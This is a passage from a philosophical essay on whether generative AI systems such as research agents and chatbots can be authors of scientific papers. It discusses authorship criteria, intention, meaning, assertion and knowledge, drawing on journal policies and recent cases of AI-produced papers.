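# Whether generative AI systems can be authors of scientific texts

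## Scientific authorship and how language models write

The byline of a scientific paper is the list of names beneath its title. The people listed receive credit for the work, and everyone else, from editors to hiring committees, treats them as responsible for it. Whether anything other than a person belongs in the byline was long a curiosity, but large language models ("models" for short) have made it a practical question. These are neural networks trained to continue text and then trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks, and systems built on them now produce whole papers.

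Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe one such system, The AI Scientist, which generates a research idea, codes and runs the experiments and writes the manuscript. With the organisers' consent, they submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three averaged 6.33, above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance. The team withdrew it, as planned from the start, but the organisers said it would otherwise in all likelihood have been accepted. The bar was modest, as the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, against 32 percent at the main conference. The team had also picked the three papers as the most promising from a larger set. AI systems have since gone much further in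 mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Journals still do not accept generative AI systems as authors. *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process* (Chigwada and Ngulube, 2026) compares the policies of Emerald, Frontiers, Sage, and Taylor and Francis, and finds that they differ on many points but all forbid naming an AI tool as an author. A system can therefore do most of the work on a paper that passes review and still not be listed as an author. Whether the journals are right depends on the purpose of authorship.

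### What a byline does

In *What's the Point of Authors?* (2024), the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote distinguishes five functions of naming an author. He had physicists and ghostwriters in mind, but his list also applies well to AI.

One job of authorship is to allocate credit. Many people feel that something went wrong when Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA left out Rosalind Franklin, even though she published her own results in the same issue of the journal. The byline seems to misrepresent who achieved what. Habgood-Coote holds that anyone who contributed intellectual or practical labour deserves some credit. He also doubts that only humans can earn it, and points to a 2010 publication that listed several bonobos as authors.

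A byline also presents the author as a speaker. Publishing a paper resembles making an assertion in conversation, where the speaker presents something as true and takes responsibility for its truth. Habgood-Coote associates four norms with assertion. Speakers should believe what they claim (sincerity), avoid contradicting themselves (consistency and coherence), defend a claim or take it back when challenged (defend or retract), and assert only what they know (the knowledge norm). Philosophers dispute these norms, especially the last. Most of the case against AI authors comes from the author's role as a speaker. If authors must believe and know what they assert, then a system without beliefs or knowledge cannot be an author.

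Norms about what an author must know are looser when a paper has several authors. A research group might require every member to know every claim in the paper. It might instead require only that each claim be known by at least one member, that one member know them all, or that the group as a whole know them even if no member does. Under all but the first of these norms, some co-authors may be ignorant of much of what the paper claims. A model's lack of knowledge would therefore not by itself rule it out as one of several co-authors, unless the objection is that an author must be able to know something.

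Bylines also serve readers and the research community. Nobody can check all the data collection behind a paper, so readers use the author's record as some guide to whether to trust it. Names make researchers accountable, because the community can praise them for good work and censure them for bad, which gives them a reason to be careful. Finally, bylines create an intellectual marketplace. Knowledge is a public good, and a researcher who produces it gives it away, but the recognition that comes with publication is a private reward, which she can turn into a job, a promotion or a prize.

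No single rule for choosing authors serves all five purposes, and Habgood-Coote thinks this is why disputes about bylines never end. His clearest example is Gaspard de Prony's project to compute tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions in revolutionary France. Prony employed political refugees and out-of-work hairdressers who, by his account, knew no mathematics beyond addition and subtraction. The hairdressers belong on the byline if it records labour, but if it identifies a speaker, only Prony does, perhaps with the mathematicians who assisted him, because nobody else could vouch for, defend or correct the tables. The hairdressers are a fair precedent for a model in a research team, with the large difference that they carried out steps Prony had laid down, whereas OpenAI's model found the arguments itself.

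Habgood-Coote proposes replacing the author with four roles. A *contributor* put labour into the project, a *writer* helped to write it up, a *spokesperson* coordinates replies to criticism and decisions about retraction, and a *guarantor* gives their word that the claims are true. His own paper follows this scheme, naming about forty contributors and listing him as the only writer, spokesperson and guarantor.

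### Who qualifies under the journals' rules

Journals have gone the other way and kept all the jobs bundled together. The standard definition, especially in medicine, comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four criteria:

1. a substantial contribution to conceiving or designing the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
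2. drafting the text, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version that goes to print;
4. agreement to be accountable for every aspect of the work, so that any question about its accuracy or integrity gets a proper investigation.

Someone who meets only three of the four criteria does not qualify as an author. People who only raised the money, supervised the laboratory or edited the prose go in the acknowledgments. The byline must include everyone who meets all four criteria, and senior colleagues may not exclude a junior one by denying them a chance to revise or approve the draft.

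An AI system that analyses data and drafts the text arguably meets the first two ICMJE criteria for authorship. ICMJE excludes chatbots under the fourth criterion because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Authors must meet all four criteria, so a system that fails this one cannot be an author, however much it contributed.

Because ICMJE requires an author to meet all of its criteria, a paper can have no author. Habgood-Coote notes that this happens if a team divides its labour so that no member meets every criterion. The AI Scientist's workshop papers come close to this. People chose which outputs to submit, but they changed nothing between the idea and the finished manuscript. Building the system and choosing among its results may count as a substantial contribution to the work. If not, those papers had no authors, human or otherwise, under ICMJE's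 rules, though these rules do not govern machine-learning workshops.

Bylines often don't match the definition of authorship. A ghost author contributed enough to be an author but goes unnamed, often because a company wants to hide its part in the research. An honorary author is named without having earned it. Using the ICMJE criteria, *And the credit goes to …* found ghost authorship in about 3 percent of some 1,880 social science papers and honorary authorship in about 43 percent. In *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, a meta-analysis of surveys, the estimate depended heavily on how the question was asked. When shown the criteria, 18 percent of researchers said that their latest paper had an honorary author. The figure was 51 percent when respondents listed what each co-author had done and the analysts compared the lists with the criteria. The surveys were of low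 quality, but both estimates suggest that honorary authorship is common.

Honorary authorship violates the criteria, but it counts as misconduct, so it does not show that the criteria are a fiction or that a model might as well be listed. Very large collaborations are a harder case, because they depart from the criteria openly and the field accepts it. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson listed 5,154 authors, some of whom had died by the time it appeared and many of whom had not read it. Particle physicists evidently tolerate authors who could not defend the paper, although all of them were people who could once have been asked questions.

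### How a model produces text

Several arguments about AI authorship depend on how language models write. A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the paper is complete.

Developers obtain those probabilities in stages. They first run an enormous body of text through the network and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This stage does not reward truth as such, so it can raise the probability of a falsehood that many people have written down, although a network has to pick up a great many facts to predict text well. At this point the network continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into an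 assistant, developers train it further on examples of requests with good replies and on people's ratings of its answers.

The model then practises, through reinforcement learning, on tasks whose results can be checked, such as a program that must pass its tests or a mathematical problem with a known answer. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher interviewed by Scientific American, describes this as rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad, which makes the good behaviour more likely. His colleague Hsu adds that the team also let the model "think" for hours on problems previously given minutes. During that time the model generates working notes, in which it can try and abandon approaches before answering.

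Language models do produce text by predicting the next word, but later training changes their predictions. After training on tasks whose answers are checked, a model gives a token a high probability partly because similar tokens led to correct results, and no longer only because a person would probably have written it. The common remark that truth plays no part in a model's design was more accurate for the chatbots of 2022 than it is for the systems now proving theorems. Philosophers disagree about whether selecting for correct answers gives a system anything like an aim of its own.

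The last step is to connect the model to tools. The model writes some of its text as commands, which ordinary software runs, returning the results as more text for the model to continue from. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, call systems that can carry out research independently in this way "AI research agents". One such system, The AI Scientist, proposes ideas and searches a database of publications to discard those too close to existing work. It writes code, runs the experiment and takes notes on each result in the style of a laboratory journal. It then fills in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and plots, and searches the database again in 20 rounds for literature to cite. When this goes well, a sentence in the paper reporting a drop in accuracy is based on an experiment that was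 run and showed that drop.

Yamada and colleagues list faulty implementations, weak methods and inaccurate citations among the common failures of automated research, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites independent evaluations that found wrong numbers and hidden methodological problems. Later systems work at a larger scale. *FARS* (2026) reports 282 expert reviews of 140 papers from a fully automated system. The experts found occasional strong work but scored the papers markedly lower than an automated reviewer did. Editors care who the author is largely because somebody has to find and correct such errors.

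### Composition, credit and answerability

"Who is the author?" combines three questions: who composed the words, who deserves credit for the result, and who is responsible for the claims. They are easy to confuse because they have the same answer when a scholar works alone.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results on long-standing open problems. The model had generated the mathematical arguments, and people then prepared the manuscripts with it. OpenAI insisted that claiming human authorship for a proof that came entirely from an AI system would misrepresent how the result was produced, but the company took responsibility for the proofs being correct. In Habgood-Coote's scheme, the model was a contributor and part-writer, while OpenAI was the spokesperson and guarantor, a division of roles that a single list of authors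 cannot record.

Two months later, OpenAI had to act on the promise to answer for a model's work. One day after posting its 722 manuscripts, it withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. Retraction Watch reported the withdrawal as the company's act. The model had produced the error, but no one could contact it to answer for the mistake.

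People can still dispute credit when a machine has done much of the work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, using roughly 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related research with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned of from them. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to drop Alpöge from the authorship because he worked for a competitor.

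Philosophers' views on whether an AI system can be an author fall into three groups. Conservatism is the view that present AI systems are not authors, because they lack the mental states and responsibilities that authors have. Liberalism is the view that they are authors of what they produce, in the same sense that people are. Moderatism is the view that we may treat them as authors without ascribing real beliefs or intentions to them. All three can accept that a model composed the words of The AI Scientist's workshop paper, but they disagree about what else authorship requires.

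## The argument that an author must intend what is written

Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) give the fullest defence of conservatism in *Authorship and ChatGPT*. They start from what people ordinarily do when they write, define an author as someone who does this, and argue that ChatGPT does not do it.

### Normal writing

They call the ordinary case "normal writing" and give it six conditions:

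1. someone writes the text intentionally, knowing that they are writing;
2. the writer intends to write about something in particular, and knows what it is;
3. the writer addresses a readership;
4. the text is about something;
5. the writer wants the text to have some effect on its readers, such as informing, warning or amusing them;
6. the writer uses their own words.

The second condition concerns the writer's mind, while the fourth concerns the text. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the fact that a text is about something, which is different from doing something on purpose. The sixth condition comes from the medieval theologian Bonaventure, who distinguished the author, who writes his own words, from the scribe, who copies, the compiler, who assembles other people's passages, and the commentator, who adds his own words to someone else's.

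Van Woudenberg and colleagues define an author as someone who engages, or has engaged, in normal writing. They specify "normal" because people sometimes write under hypnosis, jot down notes for themselves or compose nonsense verse for fun. They treat four conditions as essential: the writer knows that they are writing, knows what they are writing about and uses their own words, and the text is about something. Writers usually also address readers and want to affect them, but neither is required, so a private diary can have an author.

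The definition is circular as worded, because its first condition already mentions "an author" who writes, but replacing "author" with "someone", as in the list above, fixes this. A more serious problem is that some acknowledged authors fail the second condition. In 1920 the surrealists André Breton and Philippe Soupault published *Les champs magnétiques*, which they wrote automatically, without deciding beforehand what it would be about. The Amsterdam philosophers mention the book as an exception to normal writing, yet few people would deny that Breton and Soupault are its authors. Breton counts as an author because he wrote other books normally, but that does not explain why he is an author of this one. A better explanation is that he and Soupault adopted the text as theirs when they published it, which the conservative theory can accommodate, as the case of the snail below will show.

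### The conservative argument

The argument itself has two premises:

- If ChatGPT authors its texts, then it has the features of an agent on which authorship depends, such as intentions, beliefs and the capacity to bear responsibility.
- ChatGPT lacks those features.

It follows that ChatGPT does not author its texts. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. The first premise is about what authorship is, so no new model could refute it. The second describes particular systems at a particular time. Van Woudenberg and colleagues, who submitted their paper in August 2023, extend it to every language model that falls short of strong general AI, but they do not say that no AI could ever be an author. They compare "ChatGPT cannot be an agent" to telling a person that she cannot be immortal, which is true given her present constitution even if a future biological enhancement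 might change that.

Their support for the first premise is an account of why people call anyone an author. The main purpose, they say, is to make someone responsible for the existence and content of a text, and this allows people to do five things:

- *Ledger*: keep a running record of a writer as accurate or careless, kind or cruel, the way a critic judges a novelist's whole output.
- *Answerability*: work out who must explain the text and justify what it says.
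- *Desert*: decide what the writer has coming, whether that is a prize, a polite silence or a punishment.
- *Gravity*: judge how seriously to take the text. A declaration of war means one thing from a president and another from somebody's little niece.
- *Compensation*: settle who collects the royalties, and who owes an apology, a retraction or damages.

They argue that none of these applies to a text by ChatGPT. A reader can call the text superficial, but there is no one to call careless, and no one who can say what a sentence was supposed to mean. OpenAI is responsible for making such texts possible, but only an author would be responsible for their content. Similarly, a gun manufacturer may bear some responsibility for gun violence, but not the same responsibility as the murderer.

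This works better for some of the functions than for others. It is hard to see what ChatGPT could deserve. But readers can keep a record of how often a given model makes mistakes and trust its next text accordingly, much as they would with a thermometer. The Amsterdam philosophers partly concede this when they allow that independent evidence, such as a study of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions, can justify relying on it. If so, readers can get one of the things they want from an author's name, a guide to how far to trust the text, without the author being an agent. The philosophers' list of functions also favours responsibility from the start. It includes recording who did the work, the first purpose that Habgood-Coote finds in a byline, only indirectly, through what a writer deserves.

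### A chatbot and a research agent

The second premise is about particular systems, so its truth may depend on the system. A user might, for example, ask a 2023 chatbot for a paragraph on Kant's moral theory. Van Woudenberg and colleagues find that such a program fails five of the six conditions. It does not know that it is writing or what it is writing about. Its makers want it to have users, but the program itself no more addresses anyone than a watch does. It does not aim to affect readers, and nobody owns the words. It meets only the condition that the text be about something, since the paragraph is about Kant.

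Suppose that a laboratory in 2026 gives an AI research agent a broad topic and a computing budget. The agent chooses a hypothesis, writes a plan and starts the experiments. When one crashes, it corrects the code. The result goes against the hypothesis, so the agent revises the plan and drafts a paper reporting the negative finding. The AI Scientist already does most of this.

Both texts are about something, but the agent's text has a connection to its subject that the chatbot's lacks. The Amsterdam philosophers say that when ChatGPT produces "some apples are red", no relation between its processing and red apples explains the sentence. The agent's negative finding depends on its subject, because a properly working agent would have written something else if the experiment had gone the other way.

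The verdicts differ most on whether the system knows what it is writing about. The chatbot's subject came from the user, whereas the agent's plan existed before the paper and determined much of what went into it. On an influential account associated with the philosopher Michael Bratman, forming an intention means committing oneself to something and so no longer considering options that conflict with it. The agent's plan works in a similar way. Stone and Stojnić (2026), however, argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that agentic processing and step-by-step reasoning only make communicative intentions harder to attribute. These additions constrain the output, they write, but the same reward model, a learned score of how suitable a text is, still guides the choice of words.

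This objection seems too quick. A person's plan also constrains a brain that was making choices before the plan existed. The reward models they describe track the preferences of human raters, but developers now also train models on tasks with checkable results. Still, a written plan might only make some continuations more likely. Experiments are needed to determine whether plans inside a model control what it writes, as a later section discusses.

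The agent also tracks that it is writing, in the sense that its files show which sections are finished. A conservative will say that having such a record does not amount to knowing that one is writing. Whether the agent has this knowledge depends on whether knowledge can consist in a state that guides behaviour in the right way, or needs something more.

The agent fits its paper to a conference template and to what reviewers there expect, and it would write differently for a different audience, whereas a watch shows everyone the same time. The people who set the task chose the audience, but a report that an employee writes for readers chosen by an employer still has an audience.

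Both systems usually meet the last condition, one's own words, if it means words that the writer has not copied, but neither meets it if it means words that somebody takes responsibility for. The agent's better planning does not provide anyone to take that responsibility. A lenient reader could therefore grant the agent every other condition and still deny that it is an author, but this objection is about responsibility and has little to do with intention.

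### Does the computation leave room for intention?

Conservatives such as van Woudenberg and colleagues deny that ChatGPT has intentions. Their main reason is explanatory simplicity. Computer science can fully explain how ChatGPT arrives at each next word without mentioning beliefs or intentions, so they see no need to attribute either to the program.

The argument seems to prove too much, because it would also imply that Kant did not intend to write the *Groundwork*. A physiologist could explain the movements of his hand by nerve impulses and muscle contractions without mentioning any intention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for denying that a system has some cognitive capacity because its workings can be described in more mundane terms. Every mind can be described in such terms, so the description alone does not show that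 the capacity is missing. The relevant question is whether the low-level operations, organised in the right way, carry out the same process as a mind does.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) finds that arguments of this kind assume that a mental explanation and a mechanical one cannot both be true, and that the mechanical one is informative enough to be the better of the two. The second assumption fails for "It predicts the next word", which is true of everything a model writes and so cannot explain why the agent reported a negative result instead of a positive one. Grzankowski (2024) similarly argues in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that engineers do train models to predict, but that this leaves straightforward questions about the models' behaviour unanswered.

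A more modest version of the simplicity argument still holds. People have evidence for human intentions that does not depend on any theory of the brain, since they form intentions themselves and can tell each other about them. There is no such evidence for models, so anyone who credits a model with intentions needs to give a reason. Piwek, in *Conversational large language models are speakers*, questions the human evidence. He cites the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber to argue that the intentions people report are typically rationalisations after the fact, and he suggests that training might give machines implicit intentions of their own. This gives both sides reason for doubt. Attributing aims to a chatbot does little to explain its paragraph on Kant. But if an agent is working around a failed experiment, assuming that it is trying to test a hypothesis predicts its next step better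 than anything an observer could calculate from the network's billions of numbers. Simplicity therefore supports the conservatives' view of chatbots, which they wrote about, but gives much less support to the same view of agents.

Under some stricter versions of the requirement, the intent must be *conscious*. Tang (2024), in *Artificial intelligence authorship*, discusses conscious intent alongside moral agency, and van Woudenberg and colleagues remark that people normally have "even the conscious intention" to write. If conscious intent is essential, a model that plans its text is still not an author unless it is conscious, and there is no accepted test for consciousness. The requirement is doubtful for people, though. Writers are usually conscious of writing and of their subject, but they seldom form a conscious intention for each sentence before writing it, and the surrealists tried to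 avoid doing so.

### Intention and the meaning of a text

Under the conservative argument, a generated text can mean something even if it has no author. Other philosophers think that a missing intention also casts doubt on whether the text means anything. They draw on Paul Grice, who held that a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to affect her audience partly through their recognition of that intention. Someone who points at a wet umbrella to tell a colleague that it is raining wants the colleague to see why she is pointing. An umbrella left dripping by the door gives the same information, but nobody means anything by leaving it there.

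Ostertag, in *Meaning by Courtesy*, applies this to scientific papers. His target is AUTOGEN, a model that researchers had trained further on the publications of a few academics and believed could improve academic prose and help generate ideas. He argues that because no agent with communicative intentions produced the text, its coherence and novelty exist only in the reader's mind. Readers of a paper assume that somebody wrote it in good faith and meant it to be coherent. If they assume the same of generated articles, they will miss falsehoods and contradictions. This warning is sensible whether or not the theory behind it is right.

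Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, take the theory furthest. They hold that the speaker's intention determines whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or sports equipment, and they extend this point from ambiguous words to all words. "Boot" can refer to footwear or to part of a car, depending on whether the speaker is using Canadian or British English, and even selecting the language requires an intention. They conclude that a model's sentences have no literal meaning because the model has no such intentions. If they are right, a generated paper also fails the aboutness condition, the only one the Amsterdam philosophers thought it met.

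Part of their case against intentions in models is that a model represents "bat" by the same string of numbers whether the word means the animal or the club, and that the encoding loses information about what a text is for. The first claim is true of the network's input, but later layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so the two meanings end up with different representations. There is also evidence against the second claim. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) could tell from the internal states of six models whether a user who shared something wanted recognition or an evaluation. These states represent the user's intention, however, so they do not show that the models have intentions of their own.

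Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but deny that meaning requires them. In one of their examples, a doctor points at a hospital room and tells a nurse that "she" should get her medication in two hours. The doctor does not know that two patients have swapped rooms or that his watch has stopped. The nurse treats the wrong patient at the wrong time, and can rightly claim to have followed instructions. The doctor's words had a public meaning that he never intended. Stone and Stojnić also point out that critics of chatbots rely on this kind of meaning. To complain that a chatbot invented a quotation, one must take its text to mean that the quotation exists. Likewise, the sign error in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts is an error only if the text has a meaning.

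This looks like the better view for scientific papers, and it does not help the liberals. Stone and Stojnić insist that a chatbot outputs meaningful sentences without meaning anything by them. This fits the Amsterdam philosophers' claim that a chatbot produces meaningful text without an author.

### The snail and appropriation

Van Woudenberg and colleagues argue that a person can become the author of a text she did not compose by adopting it as her own statement. They call this appropriation, an idea they take from the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff. If a snail crossing a beach leaves a trail that reads "I love you", nobody who watched it crawl would feel loved. But if the watcher's partner then writes underneath, "Really! —Elizabeth", the words become a declaration of love. Similarly, a gift card that reads "You're awesome!" encourages no one while it is on the shop's rack, but it may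 do so once a friend has signed it. Van Woudenberg and colleagues place ChatGPT's texts between normal writing and the snail's trail. The texts are not accidents, because developers trained the system to produce readable sentences, but like the trail they have no author until somebody appropriates them.

Appropriation may not fit the condition that authors write their own words. In Bonaventure's sense, Elizabeth's own words are only "Really!" and her name. By the definition of normal writing, then, she is not the author of "I love you", and appropriation could never produce an author. The Amsterdam philosophers avoid this by interpreting the condition as being the "content owner" of the writing, which one can become later. But on that reading, Bonaventure's scribe could become an author by signing his copy, and so could a plagiarist.

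Elizabeth differs from the plagiarist in what other people take the signature to mean. No one supposes that she made the trail or that the friend composed the greeting card, but a name on a scientific paper suggests that the person did some of the work. Appropriation therefore does not transfer all five functions. It can make someone responsible for explaining a text, retracting it or paying for the harm it does, without entitling that person to praise for having composed it.

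Science has long tolerated authors who write none of the text. Pennock (2024), in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, holds that responsible authorship depends less on writing a paper than on authorising it as a fair account of the evidence. *Authorship without writing* points to senior authors who set a project's direction and vouch for its integrity but may not write a word. It argues that, under certain conditions, a researcher who has a model generate the whole draft is in the same position. Journals would then have to accept such researchers as authors or tighten their norms, which would deny authorship to many senior scientists.

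Sources disagree over how much appropriation requires. *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (BMJ, 2026) requires only that the manuscript be reviewed, fact-checked and approved by a named guarantor, who is then accountable if its references turn out to be fabricated. Cao (2026), writing about creative work more broadly in *What Makes Creation Human?*, thinks that having the final say is not enough for authorship. A person's own reasons must shape the work as it develops, and she must be able to reject the system's direction and choose another. A scientist who had an agent write a hundred papers, then carefully checked and signed one, would meet the BMJ standard but not Cao's. A reader who wants someone to answer for the paper has reason to accept the BMJ standard, while a hiring committee that wants to know what the scientist can do needs something closer to Cao's.

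Appropriation happens after the text exists, but a text might also get its intention beforehand, from whoever gave the instructions. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which asks whether ChatGPT could create law, considers whether an AI system might "borrow" an intention from the people who operate or build it, if their intention is of the right kind. The difficulty is that someone who asks for "a paper on sleep and memory" has settled hardly any of its claims, and so has not intended the particular text that results. But the Amsterdam philosophers, again following Wolterstorff, count an executive as the author of a letter when she has told her secretary only its gist, and even when a secretary who knows what she thinks has written it without instructions. By that standard, a researcher who gives a model a detailed outline of her argument would be the author of the result straight away.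 The Amsterdam philosophers do not apply the standard to prompting, though it seems to cover a good deal of everyday use.

### The liberal reply

Liberals can appeal to the way people talk. A teacher who says "you didn't write that essay, ChatGPT did" seems to be saying something true, and it is literally true only if ChatGPT wrote the essay. Van Woudenberg and colleagues reply that people also say an automatic door "knew" they were there, meaning that its sensor responded. The teacher could say that ChatGPT *produced* the essay and make the same point. This is a fair reply, because loose talk about machines is poor evidence for either side.

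Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023) give a more radical reply in their paper *ChatGPT*. They object to the contrast that both enthusiasts and sceptics draw between what ChatGPT appears to do and what it really does. They argue that the worry about machines taking authorship away from people wrongly assumes that people once had full control of their texts. Language and writing tools shape what people think, so humans, language and technology are all co-authors. Drawing on Michel Foucault and Roland Barthes, they also argue that the author is a modern invention, which arose because people wanted someone to hold responsible for texts. On their view, readers make the meaning of a text, so a generated text can make sense without an author.

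Van Woudenberg and colleagues class this view as liberal, but only its first step resembles liberalism. Liberals say that AI systems are authors in the same sense as people, whereas Coeckelbergh and Gunkel end by dismantling that sense of authorship. Neither step helps much in deciding who belongs in a byline. If language is a co-author, it is a co-author of every paper, so naming it would give readers no information. The history that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel borrow from Foucault supports the conservatives on one point, since both sides think that people use the idea of an author to assign responsibility. Foucault expected that use to disappear as society changed, but journals show no sign of giving it up.

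The Amsterdam philosophers answer that one can deny agency to ChatGPT without a grand metaphysical theory of appearance and reality. They add that even if people have used the distinction between appearance and reality to justify oppression, this does not make it unsound. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel maintain that their view still allows standards for judging what a chatbot writes, but that people have to establish these together and keep renewing them.

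Sharifzadeh (2024), in *ChatGPT as Co-Author?*, argues that a chatbot could in principle be a co-author. The argument relies on actor-network theory, an approach in the social study of science that counts anything that changes what others do as an actor. A speed bump is an actor because it slows drivers down. ChatGPT is an actor because, for example, it can lead a researcher who seldom wrote in English to publish in English. Sharifzadeh concludes that ChatGPT can also count as a moral agent, because such effects matter morally.

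If a speed bump has agency, then having agency does not show that a system intends anything, and the conservatives' first premise requires an agent with intentions. To answer the conservatives, Sharifzadeh would have to reject that premise and then explain why a chatbot belongs in the byline when a microscope, which also changes what researchers do, does not. Teixeira da Silva (2024), in *Proposing authorship for artificial intelligence and large language models*, suggests that the ban on AI authors may come from a fear of machines that could outperform people. That may well be true of some editors, but it concerns their motives and does not address the premises.

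### The moderate reply and the racist text

Moderates accept that present systems have no real beliefs or intentions but reject the first premise, that authorship requires them. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, comes close to this position, denying that ChatGPT thinks, reasons or understands but seeing in it a new form of agency that no longer depends on intelligence. Another version relies on what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. Someone who sees the research agent's code crash can predict that it will look for the bug by treating it as wanting a result. For a moderate, a system that can usefully be treated this way may also be treated as the author of what it writes.

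Van Woudenberg and colleagues test this with a case in which ChatGPT produces a racist text. The intentional stance would explain the text by saying that ChatGPT believed what it wrote, or wanted to provoke outrage. If ChatGPT is also the author, moderates ought to blame it instead of the user or the developer. Blame is supposed to cause guilt, shame, remorse or a change of conduct, but ChatGPT cannot feel these emotions or reform itself in response to criticism. They conclude that, since nobody in practice treats ChatGPT as liable for moral wrongs, it makes little sense to treat it as an author.

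They also present moderates with a dilemma about people. If the intentional stance is the whole truth about minds, then human beliefs and intentions are also only devices for prediction, which is a lot to accept just to credit a chatbot with intentions. If people have real beliefs and ChatGPT has only the "as if" kind, then moderates must explain why the stance is enough in one case and not in the other. Conservatives can also say that ChatGPT "knew a lot about the Great Depression", as long as nobody takes it literally.

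The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who wants the stance to serve as a theory of mind. But a moderate can decline to use it that way, and say that people have real intentions and that authorship does not require them. The case of the racist text is weaker, because it assumes that whoever authors a text must be open to blame for it, which moderates deny. They can treat ChatGPT as the source of the text when explaining or predicting its wording, and blame the user who asked for it or the company that released the system. The Amsterdam philosophers themselves describe a similar situation. When a very young child says something wildly offensive, a parent may have to apologise, but that does not make the parent the one who said it.

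## The argument that an author must know and understand what is written

A scientific paper is mostly a set of claims, such as that a drug lowered blood pressure or that a theorem holds, and readers take the people in the byline to vouch for them. Conservatives argue that a model cannot vouch for anything because it cannot make assertions. If they are right, a generated paper contains sentences that look like claims, but nobody has made those claims until a person adopts the text.

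### Asserting and promising

Van Woudenberg and colleagues take their definition from the philosopher William Alston. A speaker asserts something by uttering a sentence if and only if:

1. the speaker takes responsibility for its being true;
2. the sentence explicitly presents it.

For Alston, taking responsibility for something means laying oneself open to blame or reproach if it turns out otherwise. ChatGPT has more than once produced a sentence giving Rotterdam as the capital of the Netherlands. The sentence presents a false proposition, but ChatGPT cannot lay itself open to blame for it, so on Alston's definition it has not asserted anything.

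Promising requires more of the speaker, who takes responsibility for being able to do the thing, for the hearer's wanting it done and for intending to do it. She also puts herself under an obligation to do it, and she means the hearer to realise that she can do it and that the hearer would like her to. A chatbot that outputs "I promise to help you paint your house" does none of this. The Amsterdam philosophers also consider a harder case, in which a student asks ChatGPT to promise that its rewrite of an essay will be clearer, ChatGPT answers yes, and the rewrite is clearer. A liberal can say that promising is a social practice, and that ChatGPT takes part in it by accepting some requests, usually carrying them out and apologising when it fails. The philosophers reply that this shows only that one behaviour tends to follow another. A promise creates an obligation, and ChatGPT cannot bear one.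 Scientific papers contain promises too, such as "Data are available from the authors on request", which commits somebody to answering emails years later.

Alston's definition of assertion rules out assertion by models solely because they cannot take responsibility. It doesn't mention knowledge or understanding. People who think models can take responsibility have no reason yet to agree, and neither do the many philosophers who define assertion differently, for example as speech that aims at truth or has the function of giving hearers true beliefs. The conservatives therefore need a separate argument about knowledge.

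### The knowledge rule and the luck argument

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that a rule, to assert only what one knows, is constitutive of assertion, just as the rules of chess make pushing a piece of wood across a board a move in the game. Van Woudenberg and colleagues argue that a model cannot assert anything, because it cannot know what it states and so cannot satisfy this rule.

The last step does not follow. A player who moves her king like a queen breaks a rule of chess only because she is playing chess. Liars and careless researchers likewise assert things they do not know, and the rule explains what is wrong with their assertions. The conservatives need to show that the rule does not apply to a model at all, not just that a model always breaks it.

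Requiring authors to know what they write also fits research papers badly. In *Can ChatGPT Be the Author of a Research Paper?* (The Wire Science), the philosopher Varun Bhatta points out that most published claims start out as expert opinions, which compete until the field settles on one. Einstein's light-quantum hypothesis of 1905 remained a weak proposal until Compton's experiment of 1923, and he could hardly have published it if authors had to know their claims were true. Bhatta still argues against ChatGPT's authorship, because doing research means giving opinions and ChatGPT, when asked, denied having any. That argument relies on how an early chatbot answered questions about itself. A research agent that reports evidence against its own hypothesis has taken a position, even if it would deny having opinions.

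Some argue that a model cannot know what it writes because it is right only by luck. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at the moment it happens to show the right time has a true belief but does not know the time. According to the Amsterdam philosophers, ChatGPT is in a similar position. It produces true sentences because its training data were accurate, and it would have produced falsehoods just as readily from inaccurate data. The philosophers do not call this dumb luck, since much of what people write is true, and they suggest reading a generated statement as what people who write online about the topic tend to say.

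However, everyone who learns from testimony depends on sources in this way. A pupil with a good chemistry textbook knows that water is H₂O, even though she would have believed the errors in a bad one. Her belief is not lucky, because good textbooks could not easily have been wrong about water. The luck argument is therefore strongest on topics where people write a lot of nonsense (the Amsterdam philosophers mention vaccines and climate change) and much weaker on facts such as the melting point of lead.

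### A theorem with a checked proof

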